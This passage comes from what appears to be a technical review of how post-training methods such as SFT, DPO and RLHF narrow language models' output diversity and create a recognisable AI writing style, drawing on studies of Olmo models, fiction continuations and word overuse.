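Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the start model's tendencies. If the start model gives two equally useful replies probabilities of 60% and 40%, γ = 2 changes them to 69% and 31%. Collecting more preferences wouldn't remove this bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026).

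Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. In four other preference datasets, one of them labelled by GPT-4, the chosen answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

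That is good evidence that familiar answers win more often, but weaker evidence of how much this narrows a model. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 straight into the formula gives γ = 6.7, which would turn the 60/40 split into 94/6. But the estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so α has to be divided by the answer's length in tokens. For a 100-token answer, α is then 0.0057 and γ is only 1.06. For a five-token text message, γ would be about 2.1.

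Two answers with equal correctness scores can also differ in usefulness. The more predictable answer may be clearer or better organised, in which case part of the estimated "bias" is sound judgement.

It is also unclear whether familiar text is assistant-like. The familiar reply to a friend's casual message, for example, is another casual message. Zhang and colleagues used base models to measure familiarity, while preference training usually begins from an SFT model, which may already write like a chatbot. In that case, favoring text that is probable under base models might even make the trained model write less like a chatbot. The theory gives stronger grounds for expecting less variety than for expecting any particular style.

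### Does the objective itself call for collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set. Mode collapse means that a model keeps only one or a few of the good answers available to it. Their argument rests on the ratio between two answers at the optimum, from which Z again cancels:

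log(π*(A) / π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

When rewards differ and β is small, the last term dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001, which they describe as common in reinforcement learning. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if the two were equally likely before training. With enough computing power and flawless training, the model would match this lopsided target more closely.

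When rewards are equal, as when a checking program gives every correct answer a score of 1, the last term vanishes and β has no effect on the ratio. An answer that began 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because training doesn't correct the original imbalance, and they require every high-reward answer to end up with a high probability. By an ordinary measure of variety, though, the correct answers are exactly as varied among themselves as in the start model.

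A model that maximizes the objective can also give varied answers. If one answer has a higher reward and another has a higher starting probability, one value of β balances these advantages and makes the two answers equally likely. In the example with Dana's messages in the prompt, that value is 0.405 / ln(99), or about 0.088. A developer who picks β from the usual range could choose a higher or lower value. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same relation to adjust the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely.

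These results do not contradict the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof shows only that the optimum gives a probability above zero to every answer the starting model could write. An answer with a probability of one in 4 × 10¹⁷ meets that condition but will never appear in practice.

Researchers disagree about how much the kind of penalty matters. The usual KL term averages over the trained model's answers. Forward KL, the reversed version, averages over the start model's answers and so penalises the trained model more for no longer producing them. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that choosing a suitable penalty is key to preserving variety in reinforcement learning and has been neglected. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that β, the rewards and the start model matter more.

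In the dinner example, GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for forward KL gives the formal reply a probability of 89% at β = 0.1, compared with 98% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, the forward KL figure rises to 99%, leaving about one casual reply in 80. The choice of penalty can therefore preserve a minority style, but at these settings the result is still far from the raters' 60/40 split.

### Where training departs from the theory

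All these predictions describe the optimum, and developers often stop training before a model gets there. Real models can therefore be less sharpened than the formulas suggest, but they can also be more sharpened, as an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows. They trained a small model to answer with a random choice of 1 or 2 and rewarded both answers equally, so the optimum keeps the start model's balance between the two. Across several values of β and repeated runs with the standard objective, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the start model already favoured.

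One explanation, from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, is that a model learns from the answers it writes, so a frequent answer gets more reinforcement than an equally good but rarer one. Suppose two good replies have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and bad replies make up the rest. Good replies earn 1 and bad ones 0, so each good reply beats the average reward by 0.5. The push on each is its probability times that advantage, or 0.15 for the more common reply and 0.10 for the rarer one. The gap between their probabilities widens, which makes the next pushes even more unequal. Sinha and colleagues derive this for reward without a KL penalty. Adding one works against the drift, but a weak penalty may not stop it during an actual training run.

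DPO also departs from its theory because a real dataset often contains a given pair only once, with one label. The calculation with many copies of the dinner invitation assumed that the labels were split 60/40. With a single label, agreement is unanimous, so pushing the two answers further apart always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. In the theory, β limits how far apart the answers move. In practice, that limit comes partly from the number of training steps and the need to fit other pairs with the same weights.

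The loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If training halves both probabilities, the loss stays the same, and the freed probability goes to replies that no rater compared.

The source of the training answers also matters, although the formula for the optimum doesn't include it. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model to invent random people, variety fell further with online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers to learn from, than with offline DPO, which uses a fixed set. As an online model's answers become more alike, its training data does too. The test used a single prompt, so the difference may be larger or smaller in ordinary chat.

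The derivation also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. The theory therefore doesn't cover how far a preference learned on one prompt spreads to others. This spread could make a default style stronger or weaker than these calculations suggest.

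## Comparing the same model before and after each training stage

Kirk and colleagues found that models produce less varied summaries after RLHF than after SFT. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that the same study found no meaningful difference on general instructions.

### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics, code and questions about values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each copy answered every prompt 16 times. They mainly measured how much the 16 answers varied in meaning, using the average distance between their sentence embeddings.

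The copies belong to three lines of training that start from one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers deleted that reasoning before measuring anything. The Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The developers trained the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

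This table gives the average change at each stage, as a share of the base model's variety:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

SFT removed more variety than DPO in both lines, but the averages hide large differences between tasks. The paper's scores for individual tasks give these losses in the Instruct line:

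| Task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −49% | −9% | −4% |
| Conversations about values | −65% | −11% | −1% |
| Everyday user requests | −61% | −2% | −1% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20% | −53% | −1% |
| Predicting a program's output | −9% | −63% | −3% |

DPO had its largest effects on tasks where good answers can't differ much, such as summarising an article or working out what a program will print. Stories and everyday requests are closer to Dana's situation, and most of the variety in those had disappeared before preference training began.

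The RL-Zero result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce a model's variety. It isn't a test of RLHF, because these models learned largely from checkable rewards instead of human preferences. The type of reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following stated constraints kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, compared with 88% for models rewarded for working code. Although the overall average was 93%, three of the six models kept only about half of the base model's variety on Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

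The RL-Zero models were also much weaker assistants. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, while the finished Think model solved 93%. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Their output may have stayed varied partly because training changed the models less.

### Why the data matters as well as the method

The Think and Instruct models went through the same three training methods in the same order, but lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. The Think model's SFT examples came from only two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct model's came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

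The best evidence for their explanation is how the developers built the Instruct model. Its SFT started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. The first round of SFT had reduced variety to 38% of the base model's, and the second raised it to 62%, so SFT doesn't always reduce a model's variety.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, so the variety of the examples is also the variety the model should end up with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proves a limit on how far the two can differ. Let C be the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same, let p be the source of the examples, and let q be the trained model. Then

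|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

If the divergence between a model and the group of writers it imitates is 0.01, their chances of repeating an answer differ by at most 0.1. A model that closely imitates a group, whether two chatbots or thousands of people, will therefore repeat itself about as often as the group does as a whole. The optimum of RLHF and DPO doesn't have to match the variety of any group of writers, because it multiplies the probabilities of answers according to their reward.

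The evidence is weaker on which features of the data mattered. The two SFT datasets differ in how many models wrote the answers, in their prompts, and in whether the examples include reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues sensibly recommend using more sources and more varied ones, but they didn't train two models that differed only in the number of sources. They list direct experiments on the data as future work.

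Their explanation of the DPO results is also uncertain. They suggest that DPO did little to the Think model because the chosen and rejected answers differ little for a model whose outputs have already narrowed, so each pair changes it only slightly. But much of Olmo 3's preference data came from other models, so the answers in a pair may not both have resembled what Think would have written. The Instruct model's DPO data, unlike the Think model's, also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT. Either difference could have contributed to the Instruct model's larger loss.

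Broader SFT data didn't lead to a more varied finished model. Instruct was well ahead of Think after SFT, at 62% against 38%, but the finished Instruct model was slightly behind, at 34% against 38%. The later training stages evidently affect variety too.

The habit of reasoning before answering might also explain the narrowing in Think. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning, and they conclude that this recovered no variety on any task. Their scores support that conclusion for general instructions, everyday requests and conversations about values, where little changed, but not for summaries. The variety score for summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose sharply on both news datasets. Summary quality fell badly on at least one of those datasets, so the extra variety may have come from bad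 summaries. Still, the way a model answers can clearly affect how varied its answers are, even when its weights stay the same.

### More varied words, less varied stories

On story prompts, the finished Think model scored more than three times as high as the base model for variety of wording, but almost two-thirds lower for variety of meaning. In conversations about values, the wording score also rose, from 0.24 to 0.74, while the meaning score fell from 0.41 to 0.09.

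These results are compatible because the scores measure different things. For example, the story openings "The old clockmaker wound the last spring" and "An ageing horologist tightened his final coil" share no words, so they would score as varied on wording (EAD). Their sentence embeddings would be close together, because they describe the same man doing the same thing. Karouzos and colleagues interpret their results as varied phrasing of much the same content.

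Repetition in the base model may also partly explain the rise in the wording score. Base models often get stuck repeating a sentence, which lowers the score even if all 16 answers are about different things. Training that stops these loops would raise the score without giving the model a richer vocabulary. However, the finished models' wording was less varied than the base model's on two of the three sets of mathematics problems and on one of the news datasets.

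The change helps a user who wants one good story but not one who wants many different stories. A language-model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the finished models' stories were less varied. By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, while those from either finished model amounted to about 2.6.

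The contradiction score stayed above 1 for stories in both finished models, which means the stories still disagreed with one another about what happened. In conversations about values, the Think model's answers also kept contradicting one another, while the Instruct model's mostly stopped. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's answers reflected a real range of opinion or were just inconsistent.

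### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the variety a model loses in training comes from mistakes, so losing it does no harm. If a base model gives eight correct answers to a sum and eight different wrong ones, a better model's answers will vary less because it has stopped making mistakes.

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate real narrowing from variety lost by removing errors. They measured variety among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If training lowers the first score by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, 60% of the loss is real narrowing and 40% comes from removing errors.

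The share of lost variety that came from real narrowing, rather than quality control, varied widely by task. It was 83% on prompts with explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a required format, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. Quality control therefore explains most of the loss on some programming problems but little of it on prompts with explicit constraints.

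This calculation is impossible for stories or text messages because no program can check whether they are correct. Of the six tasks, the constraint task is the most like open-ended writing, since many different texts can satisfy a word limit, and it showed the most real narrowing. This gives some reason to suspect that much of the narrowing in open-ended writing is also real, but that is an extrapolation from one task.

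### Themes, emotions and style in fiction

Most of these measurements concern content, but Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured style directly in *Narrative Flattening*. They collected 3,353 human stories, 3,023 from *The New Yorker* and the rest from writing workshops and a free self-publishing site. They cut each story off at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through. Four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model then continued each opening five times, and the researchers compared the results with what the author had written.

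To study themes, Li and colleagues measured how far each sentence was in meaning from the one before. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. An author who dwells on one thing for a page and then jumps to another gets a high score, while one who moves on by the same amount with every sentence gets a low score. To study style, they used StyleDistance embeddings and measured both the gap between the model's writing and human writing and the amount of variation from story to story. The figures for the *New Yorker* stories were:

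| Measure | Human authors | Base | SFT | DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Gap from human style | reference | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The last row is the most directly relevant to style. The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors'. SFT reduced this variation to slightly below the human level, and DPO then reduced it to about half the human level. The final reinforcement learning stage changed it very little.

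The change from the base model to SFT is hard to interpret because the prompt changed too. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. The prompt stayed the same from SFT to DPO, so that step is better evidence of training's effect. Variation among the five continuations of a single opening fell at that step from 83% of the base model's level to about 40%.

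DPO therefore changed style substantially in these stories, but it only modestly affected variety of meaning in the stories that Karouzos and colleagues studied. The models and prompts differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a small loss of variety in meaning at DPO is poor evidence that DPO had little effect on style.

StyleDistance doesn't perfectly separate style from topic, so some of the variation in the table may come from differences in topic. However, Li and colleagues checked the style result against simpler surface features that don't depend on a neural network.

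A classifier labelled the main emotion of each sentence. Conflict was the main emotion in about 20% of the human authors' sentences, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the finished model's. Surprise and curiosity together accounted for 21%, 33% and 13%, respectively. Neutral sentences made up 29% of the human text, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the finished model's. Other emotions, such as sadness and warmth, stayed fairly steady after SFT, so training mainly reduced the emotions that create tension.

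Training replaced melodrama with flatness, but the finished model was closer than the base model to human fiction on conflict, surprise and curiosity, and about equally far off on neutral sentences. On conflict, the base model was 27 points too high and the finished model 12.5 points too low. Li and colleagues' own percentages therefore don't support their claim that the finished model ended up farther from human levels than the base model, in the opposite direction.

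In this study, the differences in style between groups of writers almost completely disappeared in the finished model's continuations, even with long samples of their writing in the prompt. Every model had at least 40% of a story to work from, which is far more of an author's writing than Dana's friend would see in a few text messages. The gap in style between the three sources of stories was as large as 0.61 among the human authors, but at most 0.01 among the finished model's continuations. These figures compare the finished model with the human authors, so they don't show which training stage was responsible. They also don't show what would have happened if the preference pairs themselves had included information about the writer.

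### When DPO causes the steepest drop

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reached a different conclusion about stories than Karouzos and colleagues did. They followed two earlier models, OLMo and OLMo 2, through their training stages and found that variety fell most during DPO. It also fell during SFT, but by less, and later reinforcement learning had little effect.

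They used 53 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, each with 50 human stories. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt and was given the first 20 tokens of a human story along with the prompt, to keep the base models on task. Their measures included recall, the share of human stories that fall within the region of the embedding space that the generated stories cover, and precision, the share of generated stories that fall within the region the human stories cover. Recall dropped most at DPO, while precision was higher in finished models than in base models. The finished models' stories were therefore more often similar to human stories, but they covered less of the range of stories that people write.

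Karouzos and colleagues also used prompts from this forum and found that SFT removed about half of the variety in stories, while DPO removed less than a tenth. The training data may partly explain this, since Olmo 3's SFT began with millions of examples from two reasoning models, which left less variety for DPO to remove. The choice of measure may also matter, because the average distance between answers to one prompt can change little while the whole collection moves away from parts of human fiction. Recall would detect that change because it pools the stories from all the prompts and compares them with human ones. No study has applied both measures to both sets of models, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

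It is also unclear whether DPO reduces variety more than other preference methods do. Shypula and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning in models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. In creative writing, the reinforcement-learning models produced slightly less varied stories, but they scored slightly higher when quality was counted along with variety. In code, the difference between the methods was too small to distinguish from chance. However, some of the reinforcement-learning models had already been trained with DPO, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two methods.

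Karouzos and colleagues cite their earlier paper on domain shift, where a model learns preferences on one kind of text and then has to write another. There, how developers adapted the model to the new kind of text mattered more than which preference method they chose. This fits the Olmo 3 results, in which the same method had quite different effects depending on the rest of the training.

### Whether good answers become less varied

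Shypula and colleagues object to measuring variety without regard to quality. They gave models 100 creative writing prompts and 108 open-ended programming tasks, collected 32 answers to each, and counted variety only among answers of reasonable quality. By that standard, preference-trained models were more varied than models with SFT alone.

One way to score a pair of stories is to multiply the difference between them by the quality of each. If two stories from the SFT model each have a quality of 0.5 and a difference of 0.6, their score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.15. If preference training raises the quality to 0.8 and lowers the difference to 0.4, the score becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.26. The score rises by more than two-thirds even though the stories have become more alike.

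In their results before the adjustment for quality, stories were much more alike after preference training than after SFT. The effect size was −2.4, so the average score fell by 2.4 times the typical spread in scores. After the adjustment, the effect size was +1.5. The same language model judged difference and quality in both cases, so the whole reversal came from including quality.

For code, the researchers ran the programs to check whether they worked and whether they did different things. Preference training produced more working programs, and therefore more distinct ones in total, but a larger share of the working programs were duplicates. The gain in total variety was clear for reinforcement learning, but for DPO alone it was too small to rule out chance.

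Someone who wants 20 usable plots should care about the total number of good, different ones, while someone checking whether a model has settled into a single manner should look at how much its good answers differ. Shypula and colleagues show that preference training can increase the number of good, different answers while making the good answers more alike.

Jain and colleagues raise a different objection by counting only differences that a user would find meaningful for the task, such as a new theme in a poem. In exploratory runs with DPO and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, this kind of variety didn't collapse and sometimes increased.

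But those runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. When Jain and colleagues asked that model for five pieces of creative writing at a normal temperature, an average of only 2.2 were meaningfully different, and for advice and opinions the average was 1.75. The model may already have lost much of its variety before these runs, leaving little for the new training to remove. The result is therefore good evidence that more preference training doesn't always narrow a model further, but weak evidence about what the first round does.

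Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what the researchers counted:

| What counts as variety | Effect of preference training | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in meaning between all answers | Lower on average after DPO | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Share of human stories within the model's range | Much lower after DPO | Peeperkorn and colleagues |
| Variation in style between stories | Lower after DPO | Li and colleagues |
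| Difference between stories, ignoring quality | Lower | Shypula and colleagues |
| Difference between stories, multiplied by quality | Higher | Shypula and colleagues |
| Different programs among those that work | Lower | Shypula and colleagues |
| Answers a user would find meaningfully different | No collapse, in a model that already had preference training | Jain and colleagues |

Only one row of the table measures style. Five poems on five themes could meet Jain and colleagues' standard even if all five were written in the same voice. The results that show no loss, or a gain, are therefore weak evidence against the finding that style narrowed in fiction.

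The choice of what to count doesn't fully explain why Karouzos et al. and Peeperkorn et al. disagree about which training stage harms stories most. The models' training histories probably explain some of the disagreement.

### Models that vary more than people do

A model can vary its writing more than people do. The base model in *Narrative Flattening* varied its style six times as much as the writers whose text it was continuing, so some reduction would have been an improvement. Finished models can also vary too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measured this in four small chatbots by dividing the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than they do.

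On three large opinion surveys, three of the chatbots repeated themselves far too much, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth was closest to the human level. On programming problems, where repetition was measured by similarity in program structure instead of exact matches, the typical ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Two of the chatbots wrote more varied programs than human programmers did.

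SFT on human answers then moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below. On the surveys, all four models were within 10% of the human level after roughly 3,000 examples. A small amount of data could move a model away from the human level at first. The model that had started closest rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

This result supports the view that whether SFT narrows or broadens a model's output depends on the training examples. The experiments didn't include preference training, so they can't rule out that DPO or RLHF narrows output. They also measured survey answers and the structure of programs rather than prose style. A model could choose "agree" exactly as often as people do and still explain its choice in the same style every time.

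### Temperature, prompt format and the choice of models

Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely next tokens. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Sampling every model at the same low temperature can exaggerate the difference in variety between them. Suppose a base model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a trained model with probabilities of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, the chance that two draws differ is 48% for the base model and 18% for the trained one. At 0.6, the chances are about 45% and 5%. The trained model's variety falls from more than a third of the base model's to about a ninth, although neither model's weights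 have changed. Whole answers involve many choices, so the effect on published scores could be larger or smaller. Peeperkorn and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and still found a clear loss of variety, so a low temperature can't be the whole explanation.

The format of the prompt also affects the comparison. A chat template uses markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave finished models the same story task with and without the template, and the stories written with it were less varied on nearly every measure. Any study that gives the base model plain text and the finished model a chat prompt will therefore attribute some of the template's effect to training.

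All three studies that follow stories through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning used OLMo models, so the stage-by-stage evidence comes from one developer's models. Li and colleagues also compared base and finished versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Themes became more even and emotions milder in all three families, but the loss of variation in style was less consistent. These comparisons can't show which stage was responsible because they didn't include the intermediate versions.

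The training data changes along with the method, so a drop in diversity at the DPO stage could come from the DPO loss or from the style of the chosen answers. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same model, one with DPO on a set of answer pairs and the other with SFT on only the chosen answers from those pairs. If both models' outputs narrowed equally, the chosen answers would be the more likely cause. If the DPO model's outputs narrowed more, the extra narrowing would come from how DPO uses the rejected answers.

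## Where the recognisable AI style comes from

People often recognise chatbot prose by its headings, bullet points and stock phrases, and chatbot fiction by a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Three papers from May 2026 looked for the source of these habits, and their conclusions conflict. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* finds that post-training makes text recognisable as AI writing. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that neither SFT nor preference training is the cause. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, trace the lighthouse stories through one model's training data and find that some words typical of these stories are more common in post-training data, especially preference data, than in novels or web text.

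### Detectors and overlap with human text

One experiment suggests that the recognisable AI style comes from post-training. Base models and their post-trained versions continued 500 human-written openings, 100 each from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts as AI writing, compared with 9.2% of the base models' texts. For GPTZero, the figures were 84.5% and 2.9%. In a related test of 11 post-trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, Pangram flagged at least 95% of each model's texts, so small models have the style as well as large ones.

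The human texts also overlapped most with other human writing, and the post-trained models' texts overlapped least. To measure this, the researchers started from each word and found the longest run of words that also appears in a huge corpus of text, almost all from before 2023. For news articles, these runs averaged 11.7 words in the human text, 7.8 in the base models' text and 5.3 in the post-trained models' text. The averages were closer for opinion pieces, at 6.1, 5.1 and 4.8 words, but the order was the same in all five kinds of writing.

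The human texts overlap with the corpus partly because it includes some of the collections they came from. The drop in overlap from base to post-trained text is more informative, although a base model can also raise its overlap by reciting memorised training text. Text that looks more human is not necessarily better written. When a Claude model compared 50 pairs of continuations, the post-trained texts had a 94% win rate for fluency.

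The two groups differed in their prompts as well as their training. The base models received 75 to 100 tokens of raw human text to continue, while the post-trained models received a chat instruction that named the topic and quoted only the first 50 tokens. As a check, the researchers gave three pairs of models the same raw prompts. The detection rate was still higher after post-training, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The difference in prompts therefore explains only part of the gap.

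The researchers also found that part of the shift corresponds to a single direction in the numbers the models use to represent text. They don't attribute the shift to any one component of post-training.

### A null result from four pairs of models

Mahapatra counted 24 features, including semicolons, headings and phrases such as "delve into", in 1,000 texts from each of 13 models. A feature's amplification ratio is its rate in a model's texts divided by its rate in a human-written corpus. The average ratio across the models was 169 for headings, 50 for "in conclusion", 37 for "delve into" and 31 for bullet points. Semicolons appeared at 3% of the human rate.

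Four of the base models had a post-trained counterpart. The table gives each model's average ratio, then the same average without the model's most amplified feature. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the published averages cover all 24 features.

| Pair | Base | Post-trained | p-value | Base, without top feature | Post-trained, without top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 | 4.1 | 18.0 |
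| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Mahapatra concludes from the p-values that post-training doesn't make the style worse, but a high p-value means only that chance could explain the difference. The average rose in three of the four pairs, by between 138% and 1,194%. Four pairs also provide very little statistical power. Even if the average had risen in all four, a sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, would have given a p-value of 0.125.

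A few extreme ratios dominate these averages. In the post-trained OLMo model, headings have a ratio of 2,097 and account for more than four-fifths of the total. Headings are almost absent from the human corpus that Mahapatra used for OLMo. They are about 800 times as common in the corpus used for the other models, and against that baseline the ratio would be less than 3. One huge value also increases the spread between features, which makes a significance test less sensitive and probably explains why a thirteenfold rise in the average is not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

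The Llama 3.1 pair, the only one whose average fell, has a similar problem. About 60% of the base model's total comes from "delve into", which is extremely rare in the human corpus. Without each model's top feature, the average rises in all four pairs. This is a rough check, and one pair is imperfect because it compares two different versions of Mistral. Still, Mahapatra's own figures fit an effect of post-training better than no effect.

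The choice of human baseline also affects the comparison, because all 15 prompts asked for an essay or analysis, while the human corpora mix many kinds of document. A person writing an essay would also use "in conclusion" more often than the average web page does. Mahapatra's own explanation is that people mostly ask models for formal, explanatory text, and that once a heading or list appears, the model tends to continue in the same format. That may well explain why base models also overuse these features, but it doesn't rule out a further increase from post-training.

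The base models' habits might come partly from web text written by earlier chatbots. Pythia 410M, whose training data predates ChatGPT, had an average ratio of 1.1, compared with 12.4 for the Llama 3.1 base model. But Pythia is much smaller, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The same model pair, counted word by word

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied one of the same pairs, Llama 3.2 3B, and reached the opposite conclusion. They gave the base and post-trained versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, with the same instruction to continue. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. "Underscore", for example, rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words.

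The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. Mahapatra averaged 24 very uneven ratios. Juzek and Ward tested each word separately, using more than two million words from each model, which makes real changes in individual words much easier to detect.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters' preferences could produce these habits. They recruited people in Africa and Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters in the Global South, and showed them pairs of abstracts with similar length and content. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words the post-trained model favoured, and the other contained few. Across 4,039 choices, participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

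Even such a small majority could change a model's output a lot. If the model initially produced both versions equally often, at the optimum of RLHF and DPO it would produce the favoured version 72% of the time with β = 0.1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.01.

The experiment doesn't explain every word that models overuse. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, yet when it appeared in the version with more of these words, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward noticed this after collecting the data, so the result needs another test. The abstracts in a pair may also have differed in sentence structure or other ways that affected people's choices.

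Post-training can remove a habit too. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes in a small set of essays. The Llama 3.1 8B base model used 0.49 per 1,000 words, and its post-trained version used none. GPT-4.1 used 10.6, compared with 3.2 in a sample of published human essays. A study that averages over features or companies can therefore miss large changes in opposite directions.

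### The entropy remedy and its cost

Mahapatra argues that developers should correct the style during pre-training, before SFT or preference training begins. The proposed method, entropy regularisation, rewards a model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens:

loss = ordinary prediction loss − λ × entropy

Entropy is highest when every next token is equally likely, and λ sets how much the reward for it counts. Mahapatra trained four models with 410 million parameters from scratch, each with a different λ:

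| λ | Average ratio (human = 1) | Share of distinct four-word runs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 48.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 0.70 | 239.3 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 786.5 |

Mahapatra recommends λ = 5, which gave the most varied wording. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 786.5, compared with 48.4 without the remedy. This means the probability the model typically gives the actual next token fell from about 1 in 48 to about 1 in 787. A model that predicts language so poorly probably writes poorly too, so its high variety score may only reflect incoherence. Mahapatra interprets the higher perplexity as greater diversity rather than lower quality, but reports no ratings of the texts' quality.

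The model with λ = 0.1 is more promising because its average ratio was closer to the human level and its perplexity rose by only 11%. An average near 1 can still hide overuse of some features and underuse of others. The model with λ = 5, for example, used "robust" 4.6 times as often as the human corpus and never used parentheses. None of the four models went through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the remedy would still work afterwards.

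### Tracing the lighthouse stories

Hamilton and Mimno studied recurring content, which is easier to trace to particular documents. They gave four models five story prompts, all about as simple as "Write a story", and collected 1,000 responses to each prompt from each model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think.

At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. The words were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and one place, the lighthouse. More than half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse.

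Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because they were common in these stories, so the 88.3% means little without a human comparison. Of 272,600 human stories from Reddit, at most 1.4% contain any of the words. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Reddit writers answered many different prompts while the models had almost no context. It would be fairer to ask thousands of people simply to write a story.

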